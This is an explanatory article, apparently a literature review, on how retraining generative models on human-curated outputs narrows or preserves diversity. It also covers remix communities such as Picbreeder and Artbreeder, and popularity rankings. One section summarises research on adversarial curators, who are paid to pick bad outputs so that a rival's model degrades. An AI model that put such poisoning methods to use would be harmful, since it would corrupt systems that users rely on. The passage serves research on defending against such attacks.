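| 2 | 69% | 85% | 95% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99% |
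| Very many | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The update rule also limits the growth of an output's share to K-fold per round, because no output can win more than 100% of the time. With a grid of four (K = 4), a style that makes up 1% of a model's images can make up at most 4% in the next generation. Ferbach and colleagues therefore describe a small K as a form of regularisation, but with one curator, a small K only delays the outcome.

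### What real data does

Mixing in real data changes where the loop ends. Let s be the share of curated outputs in the training data, with real data making up the rest:

next model = (1 − s) × real data + s × curated outputs

Suppose the real data contains A and B equally often, and the candidate sets are very large. A's share then settles at 54% if curated outputs make up 10% of the training data, 73% if they make up half, and 94% if they make up 90%. The real data keeps B from disappearing in each case, but the model never returns to an even split.

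Ferbach and colleagues prove both parts of this more generally. The average of exp(r) stays above its starting value, and if s is below 1/K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the real data stays at or below ln((1 − s)/(1 − sK)). For a grid of four, this bound applies only when less than 25% of the data is curated. A loop with 25% or more may still be stable, as in the example with half curated data.

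Developers can also save outputs from the first model and mix them into later training data. This stabilises the loop too, but it keeps later models close to the first model instead of the real data.

Real data helps less if people or programs have already selected it. LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, contains synthetic images. In a related collection, LAION-Aesthetics, a reward model trained on human ratings of AI images selected some of the synthetic images. The documentation for those ratings warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A developer who adds such data to anchor retraining may be adding another round of curation.

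### Planes, and a bias nobody chose

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and an image classifier picked 2,500 to keep. When the classifier scored images by how much they looked like planes, the model produced almost nothing but planes within ten rounds.

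A second test scored each image by the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This score favours clear images, whatever their class. The class shares still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A loop that selects only for quality can therefore lose variety if some kinds of output tend to score higher. When two thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly even and the average score still rose.

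### Two curators who take turns at random

All of this assumes one curator, or many who agree. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study two curators with different scores, r₁ and r₂. For each pick, chance decides who chooses: the first curator with probability q, the second with probability 1 − q. With large candidate sets, the update becomes

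next probability of x = current probability of x × [q × exp(r₁(x))/M₁ + (1 − q) × exp(r₂(x))/M₂]

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) over the current outputs.

With these averages, a type of output that has become rare recovers, as long as the curator who prefers it makes enough of the picks. Suppose the first curator scores A at 2 and B at 0, and the second does the reverse. If A has fallen to 1% of outputs, it makes up almost 7% of the first curator's picks. If A has risen to 99%, the first curator can hardly raise it further, while B makes up almost 7% of the second curator's picks.

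With q = 0.6, the shares settle at about 63% for A and 37% for B, whatever mix the model starts from. A gets more than 60% because each curator sometimes picks the other's favourite, and A gains more from this since it is more common. Falahati and colleagues call this effect leakage.

Their theorem covers many outputs at once. Around each curator's favourite is a basin, the set of outputs that score within a small margin ε of the highest score. The theorem assumes that the two basins do not overlap and that outputs outside them lose ground in every round. The model then ends up producing only outputs from the two basins. The first basin's share, if it settles between 0 and 1, lies between

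(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

The leakage factor κ₁ is exp(−(Δ₁ − 2ε)), where Δ₁ measures how much lower the first curator scores the second's basin than their own. κ₂ is defined the same way with the curators swapped. In the example, both gaps are 2 and ε is 0, so both factors are 0.135 and the limits are 54% and 69%. As the gaps grow, both limits approach q.

Both types survive only if the curators disagree strongly enough. In the same example with a score gap of 1, A settles at 72%. With a gap below 0.41, B disappears, although the curator who prefers it still makes 40% of the picks. A small minority needs a much stronger preference to keep its type in the outputs. With weights of 90% and 10%, B disappears even at a gap of 2. Falahati and colleagues saw a similar transition in a simulation with points on a plane. The model kept a cluster near each curator's favourite point when those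 points were more than about 2 units apart. At smaller distances, the clusters merged into one compromise.

### The number of candidates matters in a new way

The result above assumes large candidate sets. With few candidates, random turns give rare types less protection. The exact update rule for the example with weights of 60% and 40% gives:

| Candidates per choice | Where A's share settles |
|---|---|
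| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 75% |
| Very many | 63% |

If a set has only two candidates, a curator can help B only when the set contains one of each type. A wins 57.6% of those mixed pairs however rare B becomes, so A slowly takes over, with its share rising from 50% to 83% after ten rounds. In a larger set, a curator who prefers B can pick a single B from among many A's. Pairs also fail to protect variety when the weights are equal, because selection leaves the model's mix unchanged and so doesn't restore B if its share falls by chance.

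A small number of candidates, K, therefore slows the loss of variety under one curator but can cause a loss under two. In a simple simulation, Falahati and colleagues tested sets of 16 to 1,024 candidates. They found that changes were slower with smaller sets, but that set size made almost no difference above 256. Their proof that the large-set formula is a good approximation applies when K is large, so it does not cover a choice between two chatbot answers.

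### Is the mixture a fair bargain?

Falahati and colleagues interpret the end state through Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from an agreement. Each curator's gain is their average score minus what they would get if the model produced only the other's favourites. The rule picks the outcome with the largest value of

(first curator's gain)^q × (second curator's gain)^(1 − q)

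If a share a of outputs comes from the first basin, the first gain is proportional to a and the second to 1 − a. The product is largest at a = q, and without leakage the loop also settles there. In this sense, each curator has influence in proportion to how often they choose.

However, the comparison covers only mixtures of the two favourites. Both curators might be happier with something else, and the loop may not find it, as the example below with a third type of output shows.

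### More curators, more classes

On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues gave each simulated curator a different favourite class and retrained the model for 25 rounds. They measured the entropy of the classes with natural logarithms, so ten equally common classes would score 2.303. They also reported FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones (lower is closer).

| Number of equally weighted preferences | Entropy | FID |
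|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1.098 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 1.357 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 1.670 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 1.687 | 35.9 |

An entropy of 1.098 corresponds to about three equally common classes, and 1.687 to between five and six. Part of this rise is expected, because a loop that rewards five classes should keep all five. FID compares whole collections of images, so a model that generates only planes scores badly even if the planes are good. The lower FID may therefore reflect greater variety rather than better individual pictures.

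Unequal weights were much less successful at preserving diversity. With two preferences weighted 40% and 60%, entropy was 0.791, but at 30% and 70% it was only 0.036, almost as low as with one preference. Entropy at 30% and 70% would have been at least 0.61 if the output shares had matched the weights. Instead, the minority class almost disappeared, so this experiment did not produce the proportional compromise that the theory predicts.

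### Two filters in a row

Curators often act one after the other instead of taking turns. A company decides what its model learns, and the public then decides which outputs to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study this arrangement. The owner picks outputs and trains a model on them, the public picks from the new model's outputs, and those picks join the data for the next round. The paper distinguishes three regimes:

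- **Same favourites.** The model soon produces only what both sides like best. Agreement speeds up the loss of variety.
- **Overlapping favourites.** Only the favourites that both sides share survive.
- **No shared favourites.** Only the owner's favourites survive, and among these, the ones the public likes best.

The paper also states an impossibility theorem. When the two sides' favourites differ, no repeated curation based on Bradley–Terry choices can simultaneously keep favourites unique to each side, give both sides equal influence, and reach an end state that does not depend on the starting model.

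This theorem does not seem to hold when the curators take turns at random. In the example with types A and B, if the candidate sets are large and the weights are equal, both types survive, the two curators have equal influence, and any starting mix that contains both types ends at 50–50. The theorem is therefore too broad as worded, and is better read as a claim about an owner and a public who act in sequence.

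A third type of output makes the difference between the two arrangements clearer. The following is an illustration with invented scores, not a result from either paper. Suppose both curators score type C at 1.1, while each still gives their own favourite 2 and the other's favourite 0. The model starts with equal shares of all three, and candidate sets are very large. In the series arrangement, the next model learns only from outputs that pass both filters. These are the shares after ten rounds, rounded to whole percentages:

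| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters in series | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| Random turns, equal weights | 49% | 49% | 2% |

When two curators filter outputs one after the other, they multiply an output's share by exp(r₁) and then by exp(r₂), so the output with the highest total score wins. That is C, which scores 1.1 from each curator for a total of 2.2. A and B each score 2 from one curator and 0 from the other, for a total of 2. If the curators instead take turns at random, the two exponentials are averaged. When A and B are equally common, the average is (7.39 + 1)/2 = 4.19 for each of them, but only 3.00 for C. C would need a score of at least 1.43 from both curators to survive.

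An even mixture of A and B is more varied than C alone but satisfies each curator less, with an average score of 1 instead of 1.1. Nash bargaining at equal weights would also choose C over that mixture if C were among the options. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, a compromise strong enough to increase its share of outputs counts as an extra basin, but a weaker one like C disappears.

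### Where the owner's priority comes from

If the highest summed score wins, neither filter has priority, because the order in which the owner's and the public's factors are multiplied doesn't change the result. Yet under the theorem for the case of no shared favourites, the owner's favourites always survive, which would rule out C.

The owner's priority comes from a simplifying assumption in *The Alignment Game* that the next model's outputs exactly match what the owner picked from the current model's outputs. The public's picks do enter the dataset, but the analysis treats the pool the owner next chooses from as if it matched the model's own outputs, so the public's choices don't affect the update.

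Taken literally, this assumption gives the owner even more power than the theorem does. If the owner likes two outputs equally, the outputs keep their starting ratio whatever the public prefers. The public could decide between the owner's favourites without ever outweighing the owner only if its picks had an influence that shrank relative to the owner's but never ran out, and the update as stated has no such term. If the public's picks count fully, the output with the highest summed score wins, which agrees with the paper when the owner and the public share favourites but not when their favourites are opposed.

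The same assumption affects Falahati and colleagues' claim that neither side can gain by misreporting its preferences. If summed scores decide the outcome, an owner could pick A as consistently as if A scored 3. A's sum would then be 3, and A would beat C.

The paper's experiments do feed the public's picks back into the data. In a simulation with points on a plane, the owner still kept most of its satisfaction. But the owner chose 100 points from a dataset of at least 1,000, while the public chose 50 from 200, so the owner's filter may also have been stricter.

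A test with the small language model GPT-2 is harder to interpret because the paper reports the owner's preference inconsistently. The owner and the public preferred different text lengths, and when their ranges did not overlap, the average settled at around four words. The public's range was five to six words, but the paper gives the owner's as one to three in the set-up and three to four in the results. Four words would fit the owner's preference under the second range, but would be a compromise outside both sides' ranges under the first.

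### Simulated curators and small models

The experiments above replaced human choices with a classifier's probability, a word count or the distance to a point on a plane. Such scores make it easy to check a theorem, but they don't change with repeated exposure. A person who has seen a thousand similar images may start to prefer something else, which would work against collapse.

The closest substitutes for human picks are reward models trained on human judgments. Falahati and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with PickScore, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic score. FID worsened to between 60 and 72 with one reward model, compared with 52 to 58 with two and about 44 with all three. Mixtures of reward models kept outputs varied on the aesthetic score only if they included that score. So adding curators protects only the kinds of variety on which they disagree.

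They also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 30 rounds on 500 answers per round. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. When the two scores were weighted equally, about 60% of the word pairs in the model's answers were distinct, compared with 47–49% when only one score was used. This is some evidence that the effect extends to ordinary chatbot text, although more varied wording doesn't necessarily mean more varied ideas.

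Real training also relies less on a model's own outputs than these loops do. The two image models mentioned earlier that used JourneyDB learned from Midjourney's images, not their own. The theory gives a direction for the effect, but its size in deployed systems is unknown because none of the studies here follows a commercial model through several generations of user picks.

### Curators who work against the users

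Some curators may want the model to get worse. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If a share φ of the curators is malicious, the change in the users' average reward depends on two terms:

(1 − φ) × variance of the users' reward + φ × covariance of the users' and attackers' rewards

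Each term also has a scaling factor. If attackers tend to pick outputs that users also like, the covariance is positive and the average reward still rises. If the covariance is negative, the average reward may fall or fluctuate. Wei and Zhang show that their guarantee of improvement can fail even when the training data includes real data, and conclude that real data alone is not a sufficient defence.

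With large candidate sets, their update is the same as for two curators who take turns at random. If 60% of picks come from users who prefer A and 40% from attackers who pick B, the model settles at the same 63% and 37%. Wei and Zhang would count B's share as damage, while a study of pluralism would count it as preserved diversity. The update is the same whether the minority is sincere or paid, so a platform that protects rare tastes also lets attackers influence the model.

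### When tastes follow the model

People's preferences can also change with what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe each output by a list of features and score it by how closely those features match users' current taste. After each round, that taste moves part of the way towards the model's average output.

Without real data, any output can end up as the only one left if it is common enough at the start and close enough to users' initial taste. The model then produces more of it, users come to like it more, and they pick it more often. With enough real data, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point.

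The CIFAR-10 experiments fit both results. When users initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to even whichever class users preferred at the start.

These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes, however. Preferences moved only 1% of the way in each round, so over 80% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds. A fixed preference for planes would have produced nearly the same collapse, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues. Also, at the settings used, the proof of a single end state would hold only if fewer than one image in ten billion were curated, while the stable runs had one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their condition reflects the worst case.

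Developers who know what they want to preserve can do so with less real data if they choose that data to support it. In one example, the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the outputs. When half the training data was real and evenly spread over the ten classes, each of the four kept only 5.9–7.7%. When only a third was real but the researchers chose it to support these classes, each kept 8.4–11.3%. The total cost was about 7% higher with the chosen data, because the example assigned higher prices to images of the protected classes.

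### Models that learn from one another

Models also train on outputs from other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that exchange data, as a captioning model and an image generator might. Each trains on real data, unfiltered outputs and outputs that people picked. If both use enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state.

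When a single model is repeatedly retrained on its own outputs, more human curation always brings it closer to its users' preferences. When two models train on each other's outputs, more curation can move a model further from those preferences. Curating the first model's outputs changes the data that the second learns from, and the second's altered outputs then become training data for the first. Zhang and colleagues show that this indirect effect can weaken or even outweigh the direct one. They measure average reward, not variety, so it remains unclear whether curation that moves a model away from its users' preferences also makes the outputs more or less diverse.

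Larger networks can lose variety without any picking. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study models that start from different real data and train partly on one another's outputs. Denser links make the models more alike. If links run equally in both directions and every model learns its data perfectly, the remaining difference between models is at most

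(difference between their real data) / (1 + λμ)²

where difference means the variance of the models' average features, λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. Groups of models with only weak links between them have a small μ and can stay different for longer.

Tests with four image models on CIFAR-10 mostly agreed, with more synthetic data and denser links between the models making them more alike. The exception was models that trained alone, which did not become more alike as synthetic data increased. Wei and colleagues attribute this to unstable training rather than useful variety.

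The formula describes differences between models, and variety within each model can increase as those differences shrink. Suppose one model's real data contains only cats and another's only dogs. Half of each model's training data is real, and the other half comes equally from the two models' outputs. The first model settles at 75% cats and 25% dogs, and the second at 25% cats and 75% dogs. Each now produces both animals, so someone who uses only one model sees more variety than before, while someone who switches between them sees less difference between the two.

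## Communities that build on one another's AI images and stories

People can also change what gets made without retraining any model. On some websites, users can remix another person's AI image, using it as the starting point for a new one. Unlike liking an image, which only shows approval, remixing it creates another image that other users can remix.

Letting each person choose which image to develop can preserve minority tastes that voting would shut out. Suppose 100 people share a collection of images, and 60 want landscapes, 35 want faces and 5 want insects. If they vote on which image to develop next, landscapes win every round and nobody develops an insect. If each person extends an image they like, they produce 60 landscapes, 35 faces and 5 insects, and the next visitor who likes insects has five to build on.

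The insect images survive only if the people who want them can find them, and a popular image can still spread very widely. *The power of pictures* (Rafner, Philipsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how some images on the remixing site Artbreeder went viral and passed on their "DNA" throughout the collection.

### Breeding pictures on Picbreeder

Picbreeder opened in 2007, long before today's image generators, and let people breed pictures much as others breed dogs. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, explain how it worked:

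1. The site showed a user 15 images. For someone starting from scratch, these were simple geometric patterns.
2. The user picked one or more by eye.
3. A program mutated and combined the picks to make 15 new images.
4. The user repeated this until they liked a result, then published it.
5. Anyone could branch from a published image, which means starting their own session from it. The original stayed on the site unchanged.

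A small neural network drew each image by calculating the brightness and colour of each point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The network combined simple functions, such as a bell-shaped curve, which produces symmetry because it is the same on both sides of its peak, and a sine wave, which produces repetition. Mutations changed the strength of connections and sometimes added new parts, so images could become more complex over time. Users' choices produced the faces, fish and planets on the site. When the researchers made the selections at random instead, the networks drew structured patterns but nothing recognisable.

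Picbreeder's users had no shared goal. One user might set out to breed an insect, but the next person to branch from the result could breed it into something else. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 images in seven years.

Branching let people evolve images through many more generations together than alone. By 2010, 88% of the images on the site descended from another published image. Secretan and colleagues found that a published image took an average of 20 generations in its own session, but 151 counting those of its ancestors. An earlier website, the Living Image Project, bred images with a similar algorithm but pooled everyone's votes. It needed 300 votes for each generation and completed only 25 generations in 14 months.

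That comparison is about speed, and Secretan and colleagues did not calculate a diversity score for either site. The labels that users gave their images are a rough guide to variety. The ten most common, including "Face", "Eye" and "Fish", covered only 14% of the images. But the collection depended on a few enthusiasts. One person published more than 2,500 of the roughly 7,500 images, and the median active user influenced nobody else through branching.

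### When the pictures became targets

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether Picbreeder's algorithm could re-create six images that users had bred when each image was set as a goal. A program replaced the users, comparing each candidate with the target point by point and selecting the closest matches. They ran the search 20 times per target, with 150 images per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

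| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Users bred the Skull in 74 generations of 15 images each, or about 1,100 images in total. The automated search examined up to 4.5 million images in each run and never came close to the Skull.

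Woolley and Stanley explain the failure by tracing the successful images' ancestors. The Eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye. The user who bred the image kept them because they were appealing in their own right, but a program that rewards resemblance to an eye would discard them. A better way of comparing images would not help, since it would reject those ancestors even more reliably. The scoring itself worked reasonably well. When the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left only the connection strengths to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

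This is good evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a poor guide to the steps that lead there, but weaker evidence that a search without goals is better at finding things. The researchers chose the Skull from thousands of published images after users had found it. Its 74 generations count only the sessions that led to it, while users had worked through over 140,000 generations in total. If Picbreeder started again, its users would probably never breed the same skull. Woolley and Stanley accept this, and say that breeding it again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for someone who was trying to. They argue that the site's real achievement was to keep producing interesting images of some kind.

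The failure also depended on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw the Skull with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections to reduce the error. Gradient descent failed on the Picbreeder network's original structure, so they first converted that network into one with regular layers. The copy then looked identical to the original. The Skull can therefore be reached when it is set as a target, though not by the algorithm that Picbreeder used.

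However, the copy was much harder to vary. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single connection could make the skull wink or alter the width of its mouth, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained copy, similar changes produced meaningless distortions. Someone who branched from the copy would probably have seen mostly broken skulls. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, found that Picbreeder images with better organised networks tended to have more published descendants. They warn that this count is noisy, because an image on the front page could gain descendants just by being there. They suspect the lack of a goal produced this organisation, but they had no version of Picbreeder with a goal to compare it with.

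None of these experiments measured whether a shared target makes a community's output less varied. It probably does, because a program that rewards resemblance to one skull will fill its population with attempts at that skull. But a single target image is an extreme case, and many more kinds of images could meet a goal such as "make something beautiful".

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a later experiment in which users bred controllers for simulated robots in mazes. At each step they could breed from their own picks (as on Picbreeder), ask the system for descendants that behaved in new ways, or have it optimise towards the goal. This method solved the mazes three to four times faster than an automatic search for novelty alone. It resembles negatively correlated sampling, where the system supplies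 different options and a person chooses among them. But the researchers measured how quickly users found a solution, so the result is weak evidence of how varied the solutions were.

### Remix parties on Artbreeder

Artbreeder offers a test with modern image generators. Since April 2024, the site has held a "remix party". Each day, the site posts one seed image, and users remix it or any other entry using a text prompt. They can also combine several images. Everyone can see the entries, like them and look up how each one was made.

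Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, analysed 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. They converted each image into an embedding and trained a model on half of the parties to identify which kinds of image were common. An image in the other half counted as novel if the model gave it a low probability. They measured complexity by counting the distinct segments that a program divided each image into.

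They then related these measures to each other with a structural equation model, here a set of regressions that follows the order of events. The parent images and the prompt come first, then the new image, then its likes and remixes. The regressions covered 65,108 images by 780 people and allowed for differences between parties, users and tools. The table converts the published coefficients into percentages, for an image one standard deviation above average on each measure:

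| Higher than average | Likes | Remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4% more | No clear difference |
| Complexity | No clear difference | 7% fewer |
| Distance from its parents | 1% fewer | 3% more |

People tend to build on different kinds of images from the ones they like. Youngblood and colleagues compare this with music sampling, where producers often reuse drum breaks because a simple rhythm is easy to change.

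In a preprint from May 2026, Youngblood and colleagues reported that novel images got slightly fewer remixes, about 1% fewer per standard deviation of novelty. But their statistical model predicted that 43% of images would get no remixes, and the actual figure was 65%. In the version published in October 2026, they used a model that fit the data better, and the difference disappeared. Novel images were still slightly more likely to get no remixes at all, but they did not get fewer remixes overall.

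The remaining effects are small. If novelty follows a bell curve, an image at the 90th percentile of novelty would get about 11% more likes than one at the 10th. The regression explains 43% of the variation in likes but only 7% of the variation in remixes (9% in the preprint). Other factors must therefore explain most of why people choose an image to build on, perhaps its subject or how visible it was on the timeline. These results are also associations in ordinary site data, since nobody assigned images to users at random.

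The coefficients also allow a rough estimate of how much the preference for simple images could change a party. Choosing parents with this bias makes the average parent about 0.07 standard deviations simpler. Children inherit about 44% of a parent's difference from the average, so complexity falls by 0.44 × 0.07 = 0.03 standard deviations in one step. Because children also move back towards the average, the total fall levels off at 0.03 / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.05. A change that small would be hard to notice, and complexity does stay flat during a party in the raw data. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that people's preference for material that is easy to modify may help explain why culture often becomes simpler as people pass it on, but on Artbreeder this preference seems too weak to have much effect.

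Larger parties produced more novel and less complex images, but these effects are also tiny. A party one standard deviation larger had images 0.02 standard deviations more novel and 0.05 less complex. Among images with several parents, the effect on novelty could be due to chance. The preprint suggested that larger parties have longer chains of remixes, which would give images more chances to become simpler. The published paper drops this explanation because longer chains were associated with slightly more complexity. It speculates instead that competition for attention in large parties favours quick, simple remixes.

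### Do the images converge?

Remixes stayed closer to their parents as chains grew longer. The average distance between an image and its parents fell from 0.45 for direct remixes of the seed to 0.30 after 13 or more steps. In 85% of parties, it was also lower in the last third of the party than in the first.

A party can stay varied overall even as its steps get smaller. If one branch has reached castles and another jellyfish, the two can remain far apart while each changes little. The evidence that images across a party became more alike is weaker. Their overall spread fell after the third step in 73% of parties, but when the researchers sorted the images into 15 clusters, they found only a slight increase in how concentrated the images were in a few clusters.

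The images' subjects changed more clearly. Over the course of a party, the share of close-up portraits of women rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the share of landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1 points. The preprint had described a convergence on themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture, but the published paper describes a drift towards the site's dominant style of portrait.

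This drift may have come from users' choices, or from the image generators if they tend to turn unusual inputs into familiar styles. The data cannot separate the two. Average novelty rose for the first six to nine hours of a party and then fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. A preference for remixing familiar images is probably not the main reason for that fall, since novel images got about as many remixes as others. People may have run out of ideas or spent less time on late entries.

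Artbreeder instructs party users to "keep some aspect of the original" while adding a twist, which limits how much each remix can change. The same rule applies all day, so it does not by itself explain why the changes get smaller as the day goes on. But because of it, the parties cannot show how varied the images would be if users could change anything they liked. Artbreeder could test this by dropping the instruction from a random half of its daily parties.

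### Stories passed between people and AI

In an experiment, unlike on Artbreeder, researchers can control who takes part. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, arranged writers in three five-by-five grids, one with only humans, one with only GPT-4o, and one with both. Everyone started with the same short story, in which John cannot find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a new writer at every position picked a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. The researchers measured diversity by how much the stories differed in vocabulary.

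In the first five rounds, the AI-only stories were the most varied, and the mixed grid was about as varied as the human-only one. By the last five rounds, the AI-only diversity score had fallen by 0.034 and the mixed score had risen by 0.098, making the mixed grid the most varied of the three. Averaged over all rounds, the scores were 0.880 for AI only, 0.860 for the mixed grid and 0.823 for humans only.

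The word counts help explain these results. People kept John, the cat and the keys until the end, so their stories shared a lot of vocabulary. GPT-4o dropped the original plot almost at once, but its stories then converged towards dreams and the cosmos. The mixed grid contained both kinds of writing, and combining two vocabularies raises the average difference between stories. Shiiku and colleagues see this as a balance between human continuity and AI novelty. A simpler possibility is that any two groups of writers with different habits, such as two different language models, would have the same effect.

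The mixed stories were more varied, but a separate group of people did not rate them as more creative. On a five-point scale, they gave the AI-only stories an average of 3.57, the human stories 2.48 and the mixed stories 2.33. The mixed stories improved over time, while the human ones did not.

Each condition also had only one grid and one starting story, despite the experiment's 879 participants. We can infer this because a grid of 25 positions over 25 rounds needs 625 contributions, which is exactly how many people wrote for the human-only grid and how many times the researchers called GPT-4o for the AI-only one. One influential early story could have changed a whole grid, so the reversal between the AI-only and mixed grids needs to be replicated. Every grid also used the same method for choosing which stories to extend, so the differences between grids come from who was writing and choosing.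 The experiment did not test whether a different method would have kept the stories more varied.

### When image generators reached an art platform

Artists on many platforms post finished work for others to like, without inviting anyone to remix it. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee studied over 4 million artworks by more than 50,000 users of one such platform to see what happened when image generators first became popular. Artists who adopted AI produced twice as much in the first month and later settled at about 25% more than before, according to the Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024). Other users' ratings of their work rose by up to 50% over time.

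The adopters' most novel works became more novel in content, but their average work became less novel. Both their most novel and their average works became less novel in visual style. Zhou and Lee also found that favourites became more evenly spread among the adopters, and that artists who explored more novel ideas might receive better evaluations from their peers.

A follow-up suggests that volume explains much of this pattern. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They described the subject of each work in words and identified the works at the outer edge of all the ideas on the platform. Artists using AI contributed more of these works in total, but these works made up a smaller share of each artist's output. For example, an artist who went from 20 works with 10% at the edge to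 40 works with 7% at the edge would make 2.8 such works instead of 2, along with about 19 more ordinary ones.

Works at the edge also began to come from a wider group of artists. Before AI tools arrived, the most successful tenth of the artists who later adopted them had made nearly 35% of these works. By the end of 2023, their share had fallen to about 23%, while the top tenth of the artists who did not use AI still held over 30%. Zhou and colleagues link the change to the release of Stable Diffusion, an open model that users could customise for unusual subjects.

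These studies describe the tools of 2022 and 2023, and neither varied how people chose among works. They do show that a platform can gain unusual works while its typical work becomes more ordinary. How the platform sorts works, for example by likes, partly determines which ones visitors notice.

### Which features have evidence behind them

The best argument for branching is that it keeps unpopular images available. Picbreeder classed an image as top-rated if it had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Secretan and colleagues found that top-rated images had on average 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for all images. These averages imply that about 280 of the 763 top-rated images had a top-rated parent, about 390 had a parent outside the category, and the rest started from scratch. If the site had kept only its top-rated images, it would have deleted the parents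 of about half of those images.

Many of those parents had received too few ratings to qualify, since the average image had only 1.4. But this is still a good reason to keep images that nobody has praised yet and to let people find them. Picbreeder helped people find them by showing eight random images on its front page. No study has compared the same community with and without branching, so how much variety branching adds is unknown.

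Having no common target is not enough to keep a community's images varied. Artbreeder's parties had no target image either, and their images still drifted towards portraits. Picbreeder's users had more freedom, because they were not asked to keep part of the original image and the site's networks had not learned a particular style from existing pictures. Either difference could matter as much as the lack of a goal.

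The evidence for combining many different parents is weaker still. The preprint on Artbreeder reported that dissimilar parents produce more novel images, and the published paper initially finds the same, with an effect of 0.030 standard deviations. But when Youngblood and colleagues restricted the analysis to images with several parents, the effect reversed to −0.047, so they draw no conclusion. Images with more parents were less novel, perhaps because blending several pictures produces something closer to the average. They were also further from their parents, but this is partly unavoidable, since a child of two very different images cannot be close to both.

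Some evidence supports separate signals for liking and reuse, since Artbreeder's users treated the two differently. A site would need to record both to capture the simple images that people find useful to build on, which likes miss, and the small preference for novelty, which remixes miss. Showing users both signals might lead them to make more varied images, but this is still conjecture.

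## Rankings, feeds and popularity counts

On a gallery that sorts AI images by likes, each visitor's choices help decide what the next visitor sees. The process runs in a loop:

1. The site ranks images by a score, such as the number of likes.
2. Visitors mostly look near the top, so the images there get more views.
3. Some viewers like what they see, which raises its score.
4. The site ranks everything again with the new scores.
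5. Creators notice what does well and make more of it. Developers may also train new models on the popular images.

Suppose two images are equally good, and one in ten people who see either image likes it. The image in first place reaches 80% of visitors and the other reaches 20%. After 1,000 visitors, the first has gained 80 likes and the second 20, even if the first began only one like ahead. Ranking by likes per view would score both at 10%, although that rate is unreliable for an image with few views.

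Popularity rankings can therefore narrow what people see while the collection stays as varied as before. The collection narrows only if creators or developers adapt to the rankings.

### Songs with download counts

The original evidence comes from Music Lab, an online experiment described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). In it, 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

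The experiment measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets nearly all of them. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

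In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the counts alone must have caused the extra inequality. In the second, people who saw the counts also saw the songs in a single column sorted by downloads, and inequality and unpredictability rose further. Sorting is the more likely cause of this increase, though the change from a grid to a column may have contributed.

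Each world became narrower, but the eight worlds differed from one another. A platform with one global ranking has only one world, so its users get the narrowing without the variety between worlds.

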